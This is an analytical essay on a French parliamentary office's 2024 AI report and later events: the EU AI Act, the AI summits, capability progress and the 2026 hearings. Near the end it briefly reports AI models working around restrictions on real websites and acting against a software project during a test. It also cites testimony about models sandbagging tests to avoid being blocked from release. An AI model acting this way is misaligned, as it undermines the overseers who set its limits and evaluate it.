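The rapporteurs take Finland as their model for AI education, where public policy helps children and adults understand the technology. Narassiguin told the Office that French teachers worried more about students writing dissertations with ChatGPT than about how to work with them on using it. She also warned against letting children depend on AI too early in their schooling. For the workplace, the rapporteurs want regular studies of how AI affects jobs, inequality and the way people think, so that the state can adjust its training programmes. They suggest a "Grenelle de l'IA", a national negotiation named after the talks that followed the strikes of May 1968.

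The rapporteurs' cultural proposals come from the same fear as their industrial ones. They describe creating French-language datasets as an act of resistance, because language models learn mostly from English material. Archives such as those of the national library and the Institut national de l'audiovisuel, which keeps French radio and television recordings, would supply part of the material. Spain had already committed €1 billion to a plan for the "new economy of language", which includes Catalan, Basque and Galician. The rapporteurs would likewise reserve a share for Breton, Occitan, Corsican and other regional languages.

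Copyright reform complicates this. The rapporteurs want to protect both the people whose work developers use for training and those who create new works with AI. They suggest debating a payment like the one European law gives newspapers when online platforms use their articles. They also mention "machine unlearning", a technique for updating a model as if it had never trained on certain data, without retraining it from scratch. But authors and publishers own much of the best French text, and if developers have to pay well for it, a small French company may be able to afford less of it than a large American one. The rapporteurs recognise the need for a balance between creators and AI companies but do not propose where it should lie.

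In December 2025 the senators Laure Darcos, Agnès Evren and Pierre Ouzoulias introduced a bill under which courts could presume that an AI company had used a protected work if there were signs of it. The company would then have to prove otherwise. The bill responds to the fact that creators can rarely see what is in a training dataset. Ouzoulias belonged to the Office when it adopted the 2024 report. On 1 July 2026 the National Assembly's cultural affairs committee adopted a report by the deputy Céline Calvez on AI in education and culture, with 26 recommendations, according to Choppin (2026), in *Assemblée nationale / Mission IA et culture*.

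### The AI Act and the danger of regulating too early

In their summary, Sabatou and colleagues call the European Union's rules complex and unfavourable to innovation. The rules are indeed complex. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, covered only uses of AI. It banned a few, such as social scoring, and set strict duties for others, such as recruitment. The European Parliament and the member states later added rules for general-purpose models. Four bodies help to apply the Act, and its timetable runs from 2024 to 2031.

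The heaviest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The rapporteurs give a common rule of thumb for estimating this:

training calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

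A parameter is a number that the model adjusts during training, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (the rapporteurs write 15 billion). Training therefore took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³, calculations. That is about a fourteenth of the threshold, though the rapporteurs place the model "just below" it. A start-up that works with models of this size would not face the heaviest duties.

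The cost may matter more to a company like Mistral, which competes with the largest developers on far smaller revenues. Joëlle Tolédano, an economist who co-chaired France's national digital council, made this point to the rapporteurs. Her co-chair, Gilles Babinet, thought that early rules favour big American companies over young European ones. Bengio objected that a threshold based on calculations would miss some powerful models, because he expected developers to build them with much less computing power. His objection does not support calls for fewer rules.

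The rapporteurs also heard from supporters of the Act, whose views the summary's short verdict leaves out. The computer scientists Laurence Devillers, Serge Abiteboul and Raja Chatila saw value in making AI companies meet standards. Patrick Bezombes, who represents France on the European committee that writes them, argued that companies such as Airbus accept strict standards because one serious failure would ruin their reputation. He added that in a new market, such as driverless cars, one company's failure damages trust in all the others, including small ones.

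Members of the Office disagreed over the same argument. Senator Anne-Catherine Loisier said that Americans find a market first and write rules afterwards, while Europeans do the opposite. Sabatou agreed that early regulation handicaps French companies, and mentioned French engineers he had met in San Francisco who had left for a less restrictive country. Narassiguin replied that American companies are quite glad to have European rules, because they can point to them to show customers that a product is sound. She cited the GDPR, the European data protection law, which pushed companies to adapt to enter the European market. She said that even non-binding standards improve practice around the world.

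Both sides relied on anecdotes. Chaize and Narassiguin had also talked to French people working in the United States, and reported that they were there for better resources, interesting projects and brilliant colleagues. Repealing the AI Act would not in itself provide any of these in Europe. Narassiguin's argument is also incomplete, because a company may welcome rules that keep smaller rivals out, as Babinet feared.

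To solve the problem, Sabatou proposed making rules at the UN, so that no region would put its own companies at a disadvantage. This would work if the major powers agreed, but if Narassiguin is right that they will not agree soon, waiting for them means having no binding rules for years.

He also told the Office that governments should regulate the uses and purposes of AI, not the technology itself. His example was deepfakes, where he wondered whether watermarks were enough or whether the law should penalise people who spread them. The principle suits deepfakes because the harm comes from a specific person's act. It works less well for a model that can help anyone write malicious software, because the police would find the user only after the attack, whereas the developer can test for that ability before release.

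The principle also clashes with recommendation 3, in which Sabatou and his co-rapporteurs ask regulators to cover the design and training of models. They also refer readers to guidance from Anssi, the French cybersecurity agency, which advises developers to analyse the risks before training.

Recommendation 15 was right to focus on standards. A company that follows the European technical standards can presume that it complies with the Act, so the people who write them decide much of what the law means in practice. Bezombes gave the rapporteurs a list of committee members with ties to large foreign technology companies, and they want European governments to choose their representatives more carefully. The standards were also late, which is largely why the Commission's "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025 asked to postpone the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as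 December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery.

The Commission had already dropped a directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which the rapporteurs also described. It would have let a court presume that a company was at fault if the company refused to hand over evidence. The rules for general-purpose models have gone ahead as planned. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. France and Germany had tried to block these rules in 2023, and the rapporteurs' witnesses criticised them more than any other part of the Act.

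## Senator Daniel Salmon's objection and the evidence since

Daniel Salmon was the only member of the Office to object to recommendation 1, and he voted for the report anyway. A press release from EELV (2020), as the French Green party was then called, describes him as a Green senator from Ille-et-Vilaine, in Brittany, and he was still speaking "as an ecologist" at the Office in 2026. He objected in two sentences just before the vote because he was worried about how the wording would sound. Two years later, one can also ask whether the wider agenda left less room for risk.

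### The discussion on 28 November 2024

Earlier that morning, according to OPECST's minutes, Salmon had said that his question was "Et l'homme dans tout ça ?" (and what about humans in all this?). He wondered whether AI would augment human beings or diminish them. He said school results were already falling with ordinary digital technology, though he accepted that screens were only one of several causes. He feared that a uniform, global way of thinking would replace human diversity and that AI's manipulations would damage mental health. He also pointed out that countries were trying to limit global warming while adopting technologies that need more and more energy.

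Salmon disliked hearing all this presented as inevitable, and reminded his colleagues that societies had managed to set limits on genetics. He thought competition was the real difficulty with AI, because countries fear being subjugated if others overtake them.

Nobody responded to the comparison with genetics, which was a pity. Many countries, including France, ban heritable changes to the human genome, even though laboratories worldwide could attempt them. This suggests that wide access to a technology does not make limits pointless, which counts against Narassiguin's dismissal of a moratorium on AI. But there is far more money to be made from AI than from editing embryos, so limits on AI would be harder to maintain.

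Joël Bruneau, a deputy, then asked whether AI was really a tool. He said that tools had so far extended people's arms and brains while people stayed in control, but that AI might come to command itself. Narassiguin replied that AI is a tool today, and that the question would arise if general AI came closer. She wanted to keep a human in the loop as a safeguard, and said that someone might one day invent an AI that develops consciousness. In the same answer, she called other risks more urgent than existential ones. Bruneau's question was the closest anyone came that morning to discussing loss of control of AI, which had been central at Bletchley.

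When Piednoir put the report to the vote, Salmon said the wording of recommendation 1 could suggest that the Office wanted to "mettre les risques sous le tapis" (sweep the risks under the carpet). This bothered him, but he said he would still vote for the report. Piednoir answered that the rapporteurs wanted to promote a cross-cutting approach that included what AI brings to daily life without neglecting its real risks, and that he thought the report was balanced. The Office then adopted it unanimously.

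The minutes list ten of the Office's 36 members as present, three deputies and seven senators. Three of the ten were the rapporteurs. Another twelve members had sent apologies. The vote shows that nobody in the room wanted to block the report, but it is weak evidence that Parliament as a whole agrees on what AI summits should discuss.

Salmon's worries were mostly social, and OPECST's rapporteurs shared many of them, including uniform thinking, energy use and the effects of screens on children. He did not defend the earlier summits or mention existential risk. A summit with work, culture and education on its programme is more likely to deal with his worries than one about the most advanced models. He objected to the wording, and the rapporteurs could have answered him by asking the summit to extend its agenda beyond risk. They come close to this in the text under the heading, where they write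 that it is now necessary to "aller plus loin" (go further) than the safety summits.

Piednoir's answer was also a little off the point. He made the cross-cutting approach sound like a way to balance AI's benefits against its dangers, but in the recommendation it is a list of subjects. Most of them, such as work and culture, involve both benefits and dangers.

### Whether the earlier summits were only about risk

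Sabatou told the Office that an exclusive focus on risk had been the rule since the first summit, in Britain. This is nearly right about the objectives of the Bletchley meeting, but wrong about the declaration governments signed there and about the Seoul summit.

The exaggeration makes Salmon's reading more plausible. Governments had already started to add other subjects at Seoul, and the organisers of the Paris summit had gone further, so a reader may well wonder whether the rapporteurs were asking for anything besides less attention to risk. If the summits had discussed only risk, the rapporteurs would only have been asking them to add other subjects.

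### What the Paris summit did about safety

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit. About 60 countries, including China, signed its final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Their priorities include wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without excessive market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability and international cooperation. They also call for a global reflection on issues including safety, sustainable development, human rights, linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

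This is close to the cross-cutting approach that the rapporteurs wanted participants to endorse. They also wanted to add education and digital sovereignty, but education appears mainly in a plan for a network of observatories to study how AI affects workplaces and training, and digital sovereignty is not among the priorities.

In a short passage on safety, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments that companies made there, and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. They set no limits for dangerous models and do not say what should happen if a company breaks its promises, although companies were supposed to have defined their thresholds for severe risk by the Paris summit. In March 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, and Mistral was not among them.

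The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Only the British refusal, then, supports the complaint that the summit did too little about risk.

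Bengio thought the summit had included important discussions, notably about health and the environment, but said it had missed an opportunity to take the major risks of AI as seriously as the science required. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity. He wanted future summits to deal with security risks and economic disruption much more urgently, because he expected AI systems to match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. Amodei sells such systems, so he had reasons to describe them as powerful, but he was also asking for more scrutiny of his own industry. The European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, titled its commentary on the summit *Au Revoir, global AI Safety?* (2025).

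Those who wanted a broader summit could also point to results. Current AI, a new foundation for public interest AI, started with $400 million, and a coalition of governments and companies formed to reduce AI's environmental impact. The rapporteurs had complained about AI's energy and water use, and neither the Bletchley summit nor the Seoul summit had produced anything similar.

It is hard to know how much of the weakness on safety was due to the agenda. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before the summit, and his administration would probably have resisted new commitments even at a summit devoted entirely to safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days after the summit, though it had not been persuaded by the French text. Safety work also continued outside the main declaration. Bengio's team published the first full edition of its international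 scientific report in late January 2025, in time for participants to read it.

France also announced its own institute for evaluating AI safety, INESIA, shortly before the summit. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, of the public research institute Inria, told OPECST that the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and a department of the economy ministry run INESIA jointly (*Compte rendu n° 222*, 2026). It brings together Inria, the cybersecurity agency Anssi, the national testing laboratory and a government team that specialises in digital regulation. He said that how to evaluate models and their security was still a very open question.

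The Paris organisers therefore did not abandon safety. But governments at Bletchley and Seoul had used each summit to set tasks for the next one, and the Paris declaration sets no comparable task on severe risks. That omission is a real loss and lends some support to Salmon's worry that the risks would be swept under the carpet.

### From Delhi to the Paris Call

India held the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Its organisers chose the themes of people, planet and progress, and set up seven working groups, one of them on safe and trusted AI. The wider agenda carried over to later summits, as the rapporteurs had hoped.

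| Meeting | How much of the programme was about safety |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Four of five objectives |
| Paris, 2025 | One of five themes, shared with disinformation and cybersecurity |
| Delhi, 2026 | One of seven working groups |

This count is crude, because one serious working group can achieve more than four vague objectives can. But it shows how far safety had moved from the centre of the programme in little more than two years.

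France returned to the subject separately in November 2026, when it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with five other countries, including Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

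The Paris Call is evidence that a government can favour a wide summit agenda and still work on safety. Its coalition is also much smaller than the one at Bletchley, which included the United States and China. Relations between governments had changed a good deal in the meantime, so the agenda does not fully explain the difference. But no later summit text on severe risks has improved on the companies' promise in Seoul to hold back models whose risks they could not contain.

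### The forecast of a plateau

The rapporteurs ranked existential risk low partly because they thought general AI was far away. On 28 November 2024 Narassiguin called it an uncertain and distant hypothesis. Sabatou reported LeCun's view that generative AI was reaching a glass ceiling. He also mentioned that Altman was delaying new versions of ChatGPT, but allowed that the slowdown might not be real.

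His caveat proved more accurate than the forecast. Developers found that models answer much better when they first write out a long series of intermediate steps, and began training them to do this. Developers also gave models tools, such as the ability to run code, so the models could carry out longer tasks as agents.

METR measures this progress with a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that the horizon on its mostly software-related tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year:

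2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

Progress in mathematics was just as fast. Gerbeau told the Office in April 2026 that AI had gone from the level of a student to that of a researcher within a year, and that some of his colleagues could now produce proofs in hours instead of weeks. The following month, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question related to P versus NP that had been open since the 1970s. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the most important result of the year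 in his field, at least for now.

None of this amounts to general AI as the rapporteurs define it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. LeCun may still be right that general AI will need a different kind of system. He has left Meta to build "world models", which are meant to learn how their surroundings behave and predict the effects of actions.

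But the low priority the rapporteurs gave general AI became doubtful regardless of whether it arrived by 2026. They had reason to expect a slowdown when they set that priority, but it did not come. Much of the recent progress came from new training methods as well as scale, so it does not prove the scaling laws, but it removes their main reason for expecting a long wait.

Some incidents also bear on Bruneau's question about control. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) described a model acting against a real software project during a test. Anthropic called the impact of its cases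 minimal, and the institute reported no harm.

These events did not come close to threatening humanity, and some took place under unusual test conditions. They still bear on the rapporteurs' contrast between existential risks and risks that are already "real and certain", because an agent that gets around its restrictions is both a real risk now, on a small scale, and an early form of the loss of control that worries people like Bengio. A summit could therefore discuss such agents without taking a position on whether AI threatens human survival.

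### The Office's second look in 2026

The Office held a public hearing on new developments in AI on 2 April 2026, with Sabatou and Narassiguin leading the discussion. Sabatou began by recalling that LeCun had compared AI research to digging until one hits a layer of granite, while Bengio had thought that general AI could arrive very quickly. He asked the witnesses whether progress would reach a ceiling.

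Patrick Pérez, the head of the French research laboratory Kyutai, said that language models had gone from primary school level to university level in some fields in a year. Laurent Simon, a computer scientist at Bordeaux, was less impressed by their "reasoning". He compared it to a novel in which a fictional character spells out his thoughts, and pointed out that a model can reason wrongly and still reach a correct answer. This is a good reason not to trust a model's explanations, but it does not make the model less capable or less dangerous. The philosopher Daniel Andler warned that researchers had never managed to get past some obstacles, which he compared to layers of granite.

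The Office also heard from Arthur Grimonpont of CeSIA, an independent French centre for AI safety. He spoke about manipulation, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that behave in worrying ways, such as deliberately doing badly on a test when a high score might prevent their release. He asked for a binding international agreement, inspired by the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, to ban AI uses and capabilities that create unacceptable risks across borders. He also objected to the popular idea that public education is the answer, which he said lets companies shift responsibility to their users.

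Narassiguin summed up the speakers by saying that existential risks "restent très présents" (remain very present), but that people had set them aside a little to concentrate on shorter-term risks. She and her co-rapporteurs had recommended almost exactly this shift in 2024. She did not say whether it had been a mistake, and went on to ask about sovereignty.

Salmon asked again what would become of humans, and compared AI in companies to a fox in a henhouse. He thought regulation was necessary but wondered whether it would be possible. Piednoir replied that nobody could stop AI. He favoured safeguards against plundering personal data and breaching copyright, but thought it unrealistic to want to go further. Andler, who closed the hearing, sided with Salmon and called his question fundamental. He imagined an inventor who makes perfect artificial legs and needs customers, and asked whether it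 would be reasonable to create those customers by amputating people's legs. He also observed that nearly everyone at the hearing supported the development of AI, and asked the Office to listen to more dissenting voices.

The rapporteurs presented their conclusions on 30 April. According to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 223* (2026), Sabatou described the improvement in AI's performance as "exponential", which is very different from a glass ceiling. Narassiguin said that parts of the 2024 report were already obsolete, but did not specify which. The Office adopted the conclusions unanimously, again with Salmon present.

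The two rapporteurs had become firmer about regulation. In 2024 they had called the European Union's rules complex and unfavourable to innovation. Narassiguin now described the rules as among the most advanced in the world and wanted the authorities to apply them rigorously and punish companies that did not comply. She also agreed with Grimonpont that users could not bear sole responsibility for the dangers of AI. The last of the seven new recommendations is for strict compliance with French and European rules. The other six cover support for research and start-ups, diversity of research, energy, training, AI that uses fewer resources, and employees' unauthorised use of AI at work.

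None of the seven deals with existential risk, loss of control or future summits. The rapporteurs had changed their minds about the speed of progress, but they did not revisit their ranking of risks, which they had based partly on a slower forecast. After the deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin raised the spread of autonomous weapons, Narassiguin suggested that the Office study this new subject, because she did not want to rely on companies' own sense of ethics. Piednoir took note of the suggestion.
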